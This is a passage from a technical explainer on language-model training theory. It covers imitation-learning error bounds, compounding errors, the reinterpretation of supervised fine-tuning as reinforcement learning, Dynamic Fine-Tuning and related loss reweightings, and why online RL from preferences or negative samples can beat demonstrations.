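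With $n$ demonstrations and a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert, this distance is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, a bound that does not include the length $H$.

They then use this distance to bound the reward the learner loses. Let $\rho$ be the probability that, during a run controlled by the expert, the learner would choose a different action at least once. If the total reward lies between 0 and $R$, the learner's average reward is at most $R\rho$ below the expert's, because both earn the same reward in a run without any disagreement.

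The important step is that $\rho$ stays the same if the learner is in control instead. Until their first disagreement, the two are in the same states, so it makes no difference which of them is acting. The shift from the expert's states to the learner's, which caused the trouble in the older analysis, therefore costs nothing here. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, the result is

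$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is average total reward, $\pi^*$ the expert and $\hat\pi$ the learner. For example, take a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations, $\delta = 0.05$ and a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end. The learner's success rate is then at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, whether responses have 100 tokens or 10,000. (A real language model has vastly more than a million possible settings, so this shows how the bound behaves and is not an estimate for SFT.)

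Ross and Bagnell's result still holds. It bounds the harm that a given error per step could cause. Earlier analyses estimated that error from the data and then multiplied it by the response length $H$. Foster and colleagues avoid the multiplication by directly estimating the probability of any disagreement in the response. This works because the logarithmic loss is summed along the response, so a policy that is slightly wrong at every step is penalized $H$ times in each demonstration and is easier to rule out.

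### The conditions

The guarantee requires the class of policies to contain the expert. For SFT, this means that some setting of the model's parameters must reproduce the distribution of the demonstrations.

The policy must also share its parameters across steps, as a transformer does by using the same weights at every position. If each step had its own policy, there would be $H$ policies to learn and the bound would grow in proportion to $H$. DAgger can still help in that case. With shared parameters, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of querying the expert during training improves on behaviour cloning for every class of policies, although such queries can help in particular cases.

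Finally, the total reward must stay within a fixed range. A single grade for the whole response meets this condition. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = H$ and the bound grows linearly with length, which is still better than quadratic growth.

Most experts also vary their actions. People word the same answer differently, and a teacher model samples its tokens. For such stochastic experts the bound, leaving out constants, becomes

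$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; R \log n\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices change its expected reward. It is at most $R^2$, so with one grade per response the bound still doesn't depend on length. But halving the gap takes about four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert. When every step earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, and asking the expert during training doesn't remove this worst case.

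If a writer of SFT demonstrations uses many different wordings but always gets the sum right, the choice of wording doesn't affect the reward. The variance term $\sigma^2$ is then zero, and the faster rate returns, up to a logarithmic factor. Imitation needs more demonstrations when some are right and others are wrong.

### The experiments behind the theorem

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training an expert network, recording its behaviour, and training a second network from scratch on the recordings. The second network had the same architecture, so it could in principle match the expert. They scaled rewards so that the total did not grow with length.

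In two of the tasks, a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, run lengths ranged from 50 to 500 steps. The gap between learner and expert hardly changed with length for the walker. On longer runs, the gap shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because those runs contain more data, and grew slightly in a simple driving game.

The remaining task was the closest to language. A small transformer had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, and it earned a reward of 1 for a valid string. Here the gap did grow with length. Foster and colleagues argue that longer strings are harder and need a more complex expert, so the class of policies must grow too, and they show that a measure based on the size of the expert's weights rises with length. The explanation is reasonable, but the measure is only a rough proxy for complexity. Because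 the gap grew on this task, the best experimental support comes from walking and arcade games.

### When the model cannot match the expert

For language models, the most doubtful condition is that some setting of the parameters reproduces the expert. A small student may be unable to copy a much larger teacher. A human writer may have looked up something the model can't see, and then no policy based on the prompt alone would match the writer's behavior.

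Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this case and find that errors compound again. They construct problems where some available model has a squared Hellinger distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, but next-token training selects one whose squared distance is on the order of $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the number of tokens. With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$ and 1,000 tokens, the selected model could have little in common with the expert even though a good one was available.

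They also prove that any objective that sums per-token losses, including those used by DAgger-style methods, has this weakness in the worst case. A different kind of estimator avoids it in theory but is too slow to be practical. For one simple class of models, they show that no efficient algorithm can do much better, given a standard cryptographic assumption. These are worst-case results, so they show that errors can compound in language models, but not how often this happens.

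### Measurements in language models

Arora and colleagues made an early direct measurement in 2022 with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model. They gave it 20,000 openings of 50 tokens each from Wikipedia articles and let it continue each one to a total of up to 512 tokens. They used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on those articles as a stand-in for the expert. At each position, they measured how far the original model's next-token distribution was from the expert's, both on the real text and on the original model's own continuations.

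The accumulated error on the model's own text grew almost with the square of the text's length, as in the pessimistic bound. Perplexity could not show this growth because it is calculated only on real text. Its correlation with the average error per step was 0.9997, but its correlation with the error during generation was only 0.40.

The size of the effect depended on how tokens were chosen. Always taking the most likely token gave 61% more error than there would have been without compounding, and the text fell into loops. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens somewhat more likely, reduced the excess to 25% with no change to the model. The stand-in expert was itself a small model and may not be a reliable guide to what should follow repetitive text.

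A newer paper, *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026), studies distillation of models that handle both images and text. It compares a student with its teacher on 1,000 responses of more than 100 tokens. The student still accumulates more error on its own prefixes than on the reference prefixes, and the difference widens with length.

*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) measures error accumulation particularly cleanly, though in streams of trading messages rather than language. A pre-trained model continued 4,096 real sequences for 500 messages each. Its output diverged from the real continuations 3.1 times as much in the last 25 messages as in the first 25, while the divergence between samples of real data stayed flat. More training on the likelihood loss didn't slow the growth. Training with a critic that scored whole sequences reduced the accumulated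 excess divergence by 26%.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's mistakes cause further mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. They edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They scored each new addition against the previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

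The more errors the conversation history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models handled long conversations better, but earlier errors still affected even those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3. We would expect this from imitation, because the most plausible continuation of a transcript full of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

Qwen3 models that had learned through RL to write a chain of thought did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have trained the models to succeed at the task rather than to produce a likely continuation. But the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of RL. These models' context also omits their earlier reasoning at each new turn, which may have protected them, and removing the history helped the other models too.

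Accuracy can also decline with length for reasons other than exposure bias. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) fit a two-parameter formula to the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on long repetitive tasks. They attribute the errors to small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism, which a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. These inaccuracies could add up even if every prefix looked like the training data.

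Recovery from errors is still unreliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) finds that four older open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, solved fewer than 40% of problems even after being shown where their reasoning went wrong. Stronger models may well do better.

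### When token-by-token training loses the whole response

A model trained on one token at a time can still learn to imitate whole responses. If it can match the expert and has enough demonstrations, a long response is no harder to imitate than an equally complex short one.

Distillation between closely related models nearly meets these conditions. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that carefully tuned training on the teachers' text recovered their abilities about as well as on-policy distillation. It also cites work in which SFT matched an RL-trained expert when both started from the same base model, so suitable parameters were probably close to the base model's.

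The risk is greater when a small model copies a much stronger one, when the writer of a demonstration knew things that aren't in the prompt, or when a long task has few demonstrations. It is greater still for agents, because a model can correct a wrong sum in its next sentence but can't restore a deleted file that way.

The content of the demonstrations matters too. The Mario agent got stuck because its demonstrations came from an expert who never got stuck. A chain of thought that includes a mistake and its correction gives the model an example of recovery, so plain SFT can teach some of what DAgger was designed to teach. But SFT can't ensure that the examples cover the mistakes this particular model tends to make.

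Even when all the conditions hold, Foster and colleagues' guarantee only compares the model with its expert. They don't assume that the expert is good, so the guarantee can hold for a model that is as mediocre as the writer it imitates.

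## The view that supervised fine-tuning is reinforcement learning with a hidden reward

People usually choose the demonstrations in an SFT dataset because they are good, and that selection is a kind of reward. Some researchers therefore treat SFT as RL with a reward that nobody wrote down. Two derivations support this view, one from importance sampling and one from an inequality, and both have led to proposals for changing the SFT loss.

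### An exact match as the reward

Importance sampling computes an average over one distribution from samples of another. It weights each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions to correct for the difference. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to rewrite SFT as if it trained on the model's own samples.

Start with the SFT update for one prompt and write it as a sum over every possible response. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for everything else:

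$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Now multiply and divide each term by the model's probability for that response. The sum becomes an average over the model's own samples:

$$= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

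The gradient of supervised fine-tuning has the form of a policy gradient. The reward is 1 if the sampled response matches the demonstration token for token and 0 otherwise, multiplied by one over the model's probability of that response.

In the four-token example from earlier, the model samples the demonstration, which is the rewarded response, 7.2% of the time, or about once in 14 tries. The weight of 1/0.072, or 13.9, makes up for this rarity, so the average multiplier is 0.072 × 13.9 = 1, the same as in ordinary SFT.

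Wu and colleagues object that this hidden reward is extremely sparse, because "Altogether you pay 9 euros" gets no reward if the demonstration words the answer differently. The reward's weight also grows without limit as the demonstration becomes less probable under the model, which they say causes excessively large gradients, unstable training and overfitting.

The algebra is right, but it would work for any text. A dataset of wrong answers gives the same formula, with a reward of 1 for each wrong answer, so the formula adds no information about the quality of the answers. The weighted reward also changes whenever the model does, unlike an ordinary reward. The huge weights never arise in actual training, because SFT takes each demonstration directly from the dataset, with a multiplier of 1, instead of sampling from the model until the demonstration appears.

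*GIFT* (2026) arrives at a hidden reward differently. It takes the starting model's next-token probabilities, multiplies the demonstrated token's by $e^\beta$, and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives the training targets. The parameter $\beta$ sets the weight of the reward relative to staying close to the starting model. If the demonstrated token starts at 0.1, its target is 0.45 for $\beta = 2$ and 0.94 for $\beta = 5$. Plain SFT is the limit of infinite $\beta$, where the demonstrated token's target is 1 and the starting model's probabilities for the other tokens no longer matter.

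### A lower bound on the average reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from filtered data. A reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which could be a person or a model, writes responses, and a filter keeps those with reward $R = 1$ and discards those with $R = 0$. The quantity of interest is $J$, the average reward of the model in training. Importance sampling expresses it through the reference policy's responses:

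$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ u(y)\, R(y) \right], \qquad u(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This requires the reference policy to give some probability to everything the model might write. For any positive $u$, we have $u \ge 1 + \log u$. The reward is never negative, so replacing $u$ with the smaller quantity can only lower the average:

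$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ R(y)\,(1 + \log u(y)) \right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ R(y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right] + C$$

The constant $C$ contains the terms that don't depend on $\theta$. Discarded responses have $R = 0$ and contribute nothing, so the remaining average is the negative SFT loss on the kept responses, multiplied by the fraction of responses that passed the filter. Lowering the SFT loss on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward. RL researchers have long called this objective reward-weighted regression.

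The lower bound is useful only if it is close to the true value. The inequality becomes an equality only at $u = 1$, where the model and the reference policy give a response the same probability. Elsewhere the gap is $u - 1 - \log u$, which is 0.19 at $u = 0.5$, 0.31 at $u = 2$ and 6.7 at $u = 10$. The bound is therefore tight while the model is a copy of the reference policy, and it loosens as training moves the model away from that policy, even in the right direction. If the demonstrations come from a person or a different model, the bound is loose from the start.

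Qin and Springenberg use a choice between two levers to show how SFT on filtered data can fall short of the best policy. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always gives 1. The reference policy pulls each lever equally often, for an average reward of 0.75. Filtering keeps only the successful pulls, two thirds of which are of the right lever. SFT therefore learns to pull the right lever two thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6, or about 0.83. The best policy always pulls the right lever and gets an average reward of 1.

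The bound is minus infinity for that best policy because the data contain successful left pulls, the policy gives them probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. SFT has to keep some probability on the left lever because the filter removed the evidence that the left lever often fails.

### Training on one's own correct answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses ordinary SFT to train a model on its own correct answers. At the start of training, the model is also the reference policy, so $u = 1$ for every response and the bound is tight.

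The first SFT step on the kept answers also matches, on average and up to a constant factor, the policy gradient for a reward of 0 or 1 with no baseline. Later steps use answers from an older version of the model, so the match weakens until the model generates new answers.

With the two levers, each round of sampling, filtering and fully fitting the kept pulls doubles the odds of pulling the right lever, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1. The average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.94. Repeated rejection sampling can therefore approach the best policy without training on failures. However, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that training without negative examples encourages the model to stay close to the one that generated the data, which limits how much it can improve before new samples are needed.

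Wu and colleagues tested rejection sampling on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. The model generated four answers to each of 100,000 questions, and about 140,000 of the answers were correct. SFT on the correct answers raised the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.9% to 24.0%, while SFT on 100,000 worked solutions from the NuminaMath collection raised it to only 18.0%. Both runs used the same loss function, so the difference probably comes mostly from the source of the text, though the model's own set was also larger and a checker had verified its answers.

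GRPO reached 32.0% and PPO, an older RL algorithm, reached 28.7%. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on AI agents, had already observed that filtering followed by SFT tends to do worse than standard RL, particularly in reasoning. RL also learns from wrong answers and keeps sampling new answers, and this comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributes.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

If the trouble is a weight of one over the probability, the obvious remedy is to multiply by the probability. For a whole response, Wu and colleagues' corrected loss is

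$$-\,\text{sg}\left[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right] \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

where sg, for "stop-gradient", tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant. The gradient is then that of the probability itself and not of its logarithm. This is exactly RL with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration.

It also barely trains the model, because a response of 300 tokens at probability 0.9 each has a total probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, which shrinks the update to almost nothing. In Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8% after training with this version, slightly below its starting score.

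The method they recommend, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), applies the weight to each token separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{sg}\left[p_t\right] \log p_t, \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

This requires changing one line of code. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) works through the derivation at the token level, where the new weight and the inverse probability multiply to 1. DFT maximises the sum of the $p_t$, which is the expected number of tokens the model would get right if it saw the demonstration's earlier tokens at every position. This is a different goal from reproducing the whole response. So the RL argument inspired DFT, but the version that follows most directly from that argument failed.

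The token version did much better. Wu and colleagues trained five models on the 100,000 NuminaMath solutions and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem:

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
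| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

On Olympiad Bench, a harder set of problems, SFT lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. DFT stayed ahead at all four learning rates tested, so a badly chosen learning rate doesn't explain the gap. Training with DFT on the model's own correct answers produced an average score of 35.4%, above GRPO's, though GRPO had only four samples per question.

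DFT also changes the shape of the model's next-token distribution. Suppose that at some position 60% of the demonstrations use one token and 40% use another. Matching those shares optimizes SFT's objective, but DFT's objective is linear in the probabilities, so the optimum gives all the probability to the more common token. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a proposition that DFT keeps sharpening the next-token distribution until all the probability is on the most common token in the data.

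This may account for part of the benchmark gain. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and at that setting a sharper distribution leads to fewer random errors. Sampling from the SFT model at a lower temperature might produce some of the same gain without a new loss function.

### Whether unlikely tokens make gradients explode

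The argument for DFT depends on the claim that SFT's gradient becomes too large when a token is improbable. In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) call this "gradient explosion" and blame it for memorisation and forgetting.

The claim is easy to check at the model's output. The softmax function turns a model's raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. If $z$ is the logit of the demonstrated token and $p$ its probability, then

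$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{p} \cdot p(1-p) = 1 - p$$

The dreaded $1/p$ is there, but the softmax supplies a factor of $p$ that cancels it. DFT multiplies the SFT push by $p$ once more:

| Probability of the demonstrated token | SFT push, $1-p$ | DFT push, $p(1-p)$ | SFT push relative to DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 100 times |
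| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 times |

In SFT, the loss gradient on the target token's logit never exceeds 1 in size, however surprising the token, and the gradients on all the logits add up to less than 2 in size. The gradient entering the network is therefore bounded, although the network can amplify it on its way back to the parameters. A batch full of surprising tokens will also produce a larger update than a batch of familiar ones. The argument about exploding weights would apply if someone estimated the SFT gradient by sampling from the model, but nobody computes it that way.

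DFT mainly changes how strongly training pushes up low-probability tokens. Its push is largest at a probability of 0.5 and nearly vanishes at 0.01, so it has little effect on the tokens that SFT pushes hardest.

Whether that helps depends on why the model gave the token a low probability. Model A gets the pens question right but words it differently, giving each of the nine wording tokens a probability of 0.3. SFT pushes each of them by 0.7 and DFT by only 0.21. DFT helps here because it puts less weight on copying a particular phrasing. Model B gives the wording high probabilities but the correct digit only 0.1. The digit is the one token B needs to learn, but its share of the total push on the ten demonstrated tokens falls from about 67% under SFT to about 17% under DFT.

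*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) makes the same objection in general terms. An improbable token may need a strong correction, or it may conflict with useful knowledge from pre-training that a strong correction would overwrite. A weight based only on the token's probability can't reflect this difference. Researchers also haven't agreed on which tokens to favour. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) compares weights and shows that the older focal loss favours improbable tokens, DFT favours probable ones, and the paper's own method favours those in between.

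Wu and colleagues' data fit the account of model A, at least for mathematics. After DFT, the least probable tokens were generally punctuation and words such as "the" and "let".

### New facts

When a model doesn't know a fact, it almost by definition gives a low probability to the tokens that state it. Wu and colleagues found the expected weakness in DFT on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries that people typed into a search engine. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They recommend ordinary SFT for teaching facts.

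Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, looked for the pattern behind such reversals using eight models and 27 benchmarks in seven domains. Where the model was strong, losses that give less weight to improbable tokens consistently beat the usual logarithmic loss. Where it was weak, the logarithmic loss did better. In between, no single loss was best. One of the losses they tested is $-p$, which has the same gradient as DFT.

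In experiments on synthetic tasks in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), DFT can beat SFT when the examples are too hard for the amount of data available, presumably because SFT overfits them. But DFT has a limited capacity to fit highly complex data. It seems best suited to sharpening skills a model already has, which is consistent with its large gains on models pre-trained on a lot of mathematics.

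### Importance-weighted, proximal and anchored SFT

Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted SFT is meant to keep the lower bound tight. It introduces a second distribution $q$, usually a slightly older copy of the model in training, and applies the inequality to $\pi_\theta / q$. The loss then weights each kept response by $q(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. As $q$ approaches the current model, the bound approaches the true average reward.

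Weighting the responses approximates drawing new ones from the current model. A response counts for more if the model now favours it more than the reference policy did, just as it would appear more often in a new batch. In the two-lever example, the method learns to pull the right lever every time. Each weight is a ratio of two products of token probabilities, which can become enormous or tiny on long responses, so Qin and Springenberg clip and shrink it.

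They tested the method on an updated version of Muennighoff and colleagues' 1,000 reasoning examples, with the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ordinary SFT scored 56.7% on AIME24 and the weighted version 66.7%, a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA-Diamond the score rose from 60.6% to 64.1%. They used the starting Qwen model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ because they didn't have access to the model that wrote the examples, so the weights in this experiment aren't the ones in the bound.

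*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) borrows a different part of RL, the cap that PPO places on each update. It treats SFT as a policy gradient with an advantage of 1 for every demonstrated token, and stops training on a token once its probability exceeds 1.28 times its value under a recent copy of the model. A token with probability 0.01 gets the full SFT gradient at first, but gets none above about 0.013 until the copy is refreshed. Reaching 0.5 would take roughly 16 such rounds. The method slows the learning of surprising tokens, whereas DFT nearly prevents it.

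Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 47.0% on mathematics after proximal SFT on long mathematical reasoning, close to the 48.0% it reached after ordinary SFT. Proximal SFT did much less damage elsewhere. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the model scored 73.9% before training, 54.4% after SFT and 73.0% after proximal SFT. Starting with a short phase of ordinary SFT raised the mathematics average to 48.2%, but IFEval then fell to 55.1%, so the cap protected this ability only when training used it from the beginning.

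*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows that DFT corresponds to a particular choice of $q$ in Qin and Springenberg's framework, and that DFT's bound is tighter than SFT's whenever the model gives different probabilities to different demonstrations. But DFT gives more weight to demonstrations that are already probable, which makes them more probable still, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. To counter this, anchored SFT adds a small KL penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

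Training on 10,000 medical exam questions changed LLaMA-2-7B's average score from 31.4% to 33.4% with SFT, 29.2% with DFT and 42.0% with anchored SFT. SFT with a KL penalty reached only 31.0%, so the penalty alone doesn't explain anchored SFT's gain. With 100,000 questions, anchored SFT scored 40.0% and DFT overtook SFT, at 38.1% against 35.7%, so DFT isn't always weaker than SFT on knowledge. But LLaMA-2-7B is a 2023 model that started not far above guessing, and newer models may respond differently.

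### The choice of SFT baseline

All these methods are measured against SFT, so their reported gains depend on how good the SFT run was. SFT on NuminaMath is a weak baseline. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, training on 100,000 of its solutions made a strong model much worse. A method that ignores surprising tokens has an advantage on such data, and Wu and colleagues themselves suggest that DFT works partly by not fitting noise.

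They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 45,000 problems with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. SFT then averaged 29.2% and DFT 38.2%, so DFT's lead shrank from 13.6 points to nine. The new data improved SFT by 11 points, more than switching from SFT to DFT did on that data.

Gan and colleagues later reran several of the methods on 100,000 NuminaMath examples as baselines for their own method. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT led SFT by only about three points on average across their six benchmarks (49.7% against 46.8%). On Minerva Math, SFT scored slightly higher than DFT (24.0% against 23.8%), and anchored SFT scored only 15.6%. With DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, DFT's average lead was under one point.

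On the MATH problems, DFT scored about the same in both groups' tests, with 64.9% in Wu and colleagues' and 64.4% in Gan and colleagues', but SFT scored 43.8% in the first and 60.7% in the second. DFT's lead was therefore four points in the second test rather than 21, almost entirely because SFT did better. The tests weren't identical, since Wu and colleagues used a subset of 500 problems and the untrained model also scored lower in their test, at 31.7% against 46.5%.

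## What rewards can teach that demonstrations cannot

Reweighting the SFT loss changes how much a model learns from each demonstration but adds nothing to the demonstrations. RL does seem to add something, though what it adds is surprisingly hard to identify.

In RL with a learned reward, people compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model to predict their choices, and RL then trains the policy to score well on that model. This usually works better than training the policy directly on the same comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the extra steps ought to be useless, because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and it may lose some. Sampling from the policy doesn't add information about preferences either.

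### When the detour changes nothing

Swamy and colleagues first prove that under ideal conditions the two routes end in the same place. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly those functions that are the log-probability of some available policy, so $r(x, y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$. Fitting the best reward model $\hat r$ to the comparisons is then the same problem as fitting the best policy $\hat\pi$ to them. Now run RL on $\hat r$, with a bonus for keeping the policy's outputs varied. The optimum of that objective gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, so

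$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat r(x, y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\hat r(x, y')}} = \frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} \hat\pi(y' \mid x)} = \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

RL returns the same policy that direct training would have found. The proof assumes that both optimisations reach their exact optimum and that reward models and policies can represent the same functions. A second version replaces the variety bonus with a KL penalty towards a reference model, and also assumes that the model can represent the best policy.

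(The puzzle is about learned reward models. A program that runs unit tests provides new information each time it grades a fresh sample, so nobody should expect the equivalence to hold there.)

### Checking can be simpler than producing

In practice the two routes produce different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise forum posts. For both routes they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model trained on those same comparisons, and used the best and worst as the new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training won by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less preference data.

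Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. The gap remained when both versions took the same number of training steps and used the same penalty for moving away from the reference model. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that redundant samples make the optimisation easier. Online training also still improved the offline policy when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, which counts against the idea that the gap arises because reward models make better use of varied data. Reward models did generalise better to unfamiliar summaries, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which needs its own explanation. Swamy and colleagues accept that some of these factors may contribute.

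They favour the explanation that checking an answer is often simpler to learn than producing one. In their maze example, checking a route only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires the right direction at every cell. If training tends to find simple functions from little data, it will learn the checker first, and RL then only has to search among policies that are optimal for a simple checker, rather than among all policies as direct training does.

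This explanation predicts that online training's advantage should disappear when checking a summary is as hard as producing one. In one experiment, the summaries were two words long, which requires hardly any planning, and online training gained only about one point. In another, ROUGE-L replaced human preferences, and online training gained nothing. ROUGE-L counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference. A model that can compute this score must in effect have learned the reference, so it could simply output it.

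These are good tests, although two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement. There was some room, since more offline training raised the ROUGE-L score slightly. The evidence comes from small models on one kind of task. If the explanation is right, demonstrations should be enough when answers are short or examples are plentiful, and rewards should help most on long tasks with simple checks, such as programs with unit tests.

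### Learning from failures

Unlike SFT, DPO at least uses the rejected responses. Lambert calls this "a huge difference" because RL lowers the probability of the model's below-average samples and so lets the model learn from its own mistakes, which SFT "structurally cannot do".

SFT lowers the probability of wrong answers only by lowering the probability of good alternatives to the demonstration as well. Training the model to avoid its own samples doesn't fix this by itself. SPIN, for example, treats every demonstration as preferred and every sample from the model as rejected. Swamy and colleagues prove that a linear version of SPIN has the same expected update as SFT, because the updates on the ungraded samples cancel out.

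In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated RL's rewards for correct answers from its penalties for wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, using only its correct samples in one run and only its wrong samples in another. Both runs used the model's own text, so they don't compare on-policy with off-policy data. The table gives pass@1, the ordinary success rate, and pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples.

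| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct samples only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong samples only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with correct samples at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

It's remarkable that a model improves by 12 points on MATH without ever training on a right answer. Training only on correct samples gave a similar pass@1 but made the answers less varied, so the model solved fewer problems given many attempts. (AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so its pass@256 figures differ by only a few problems.)

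The gradient explains how this can work. Suppose model B, from the pens example, gives the 8 a probability of 0.85, the correct 9 a probability of 0.10 and a 7 the remaining 0.05. Penalising a sampled 8 lowers its score by 0.15 and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities, the 9 by 0.10 and the 7 by 0.05. Most of the probability that the 8 loses goes to the model's next-best guess, the 9, which is correct here.

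If the 7 had been the more likely alternative, the penalty would have favoured another wrong answer. A demonstration gives the 9 directly, however improbable it was. Negative examples therefore depend on the model already having good alternatives, and Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as refining existing knowledge. Their experiment with Qwen3-4B fits this description. The model can answer with or without a long chain of thought, and it scores 94.5% on MATH with one. Training only on wrong samples raised its score without one to 94.0%, while training only on correct samples did not improve it.

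*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) concludes that RL needs both correct and wrong samples, because correct ones sharpen good reasoning and wrong ones keep the model exploring. But Lambert says that RL builds on SFT, that SFT uses compute very efficiently, and that developers can still make great models mostly with SFT.

### The pass@k dispute

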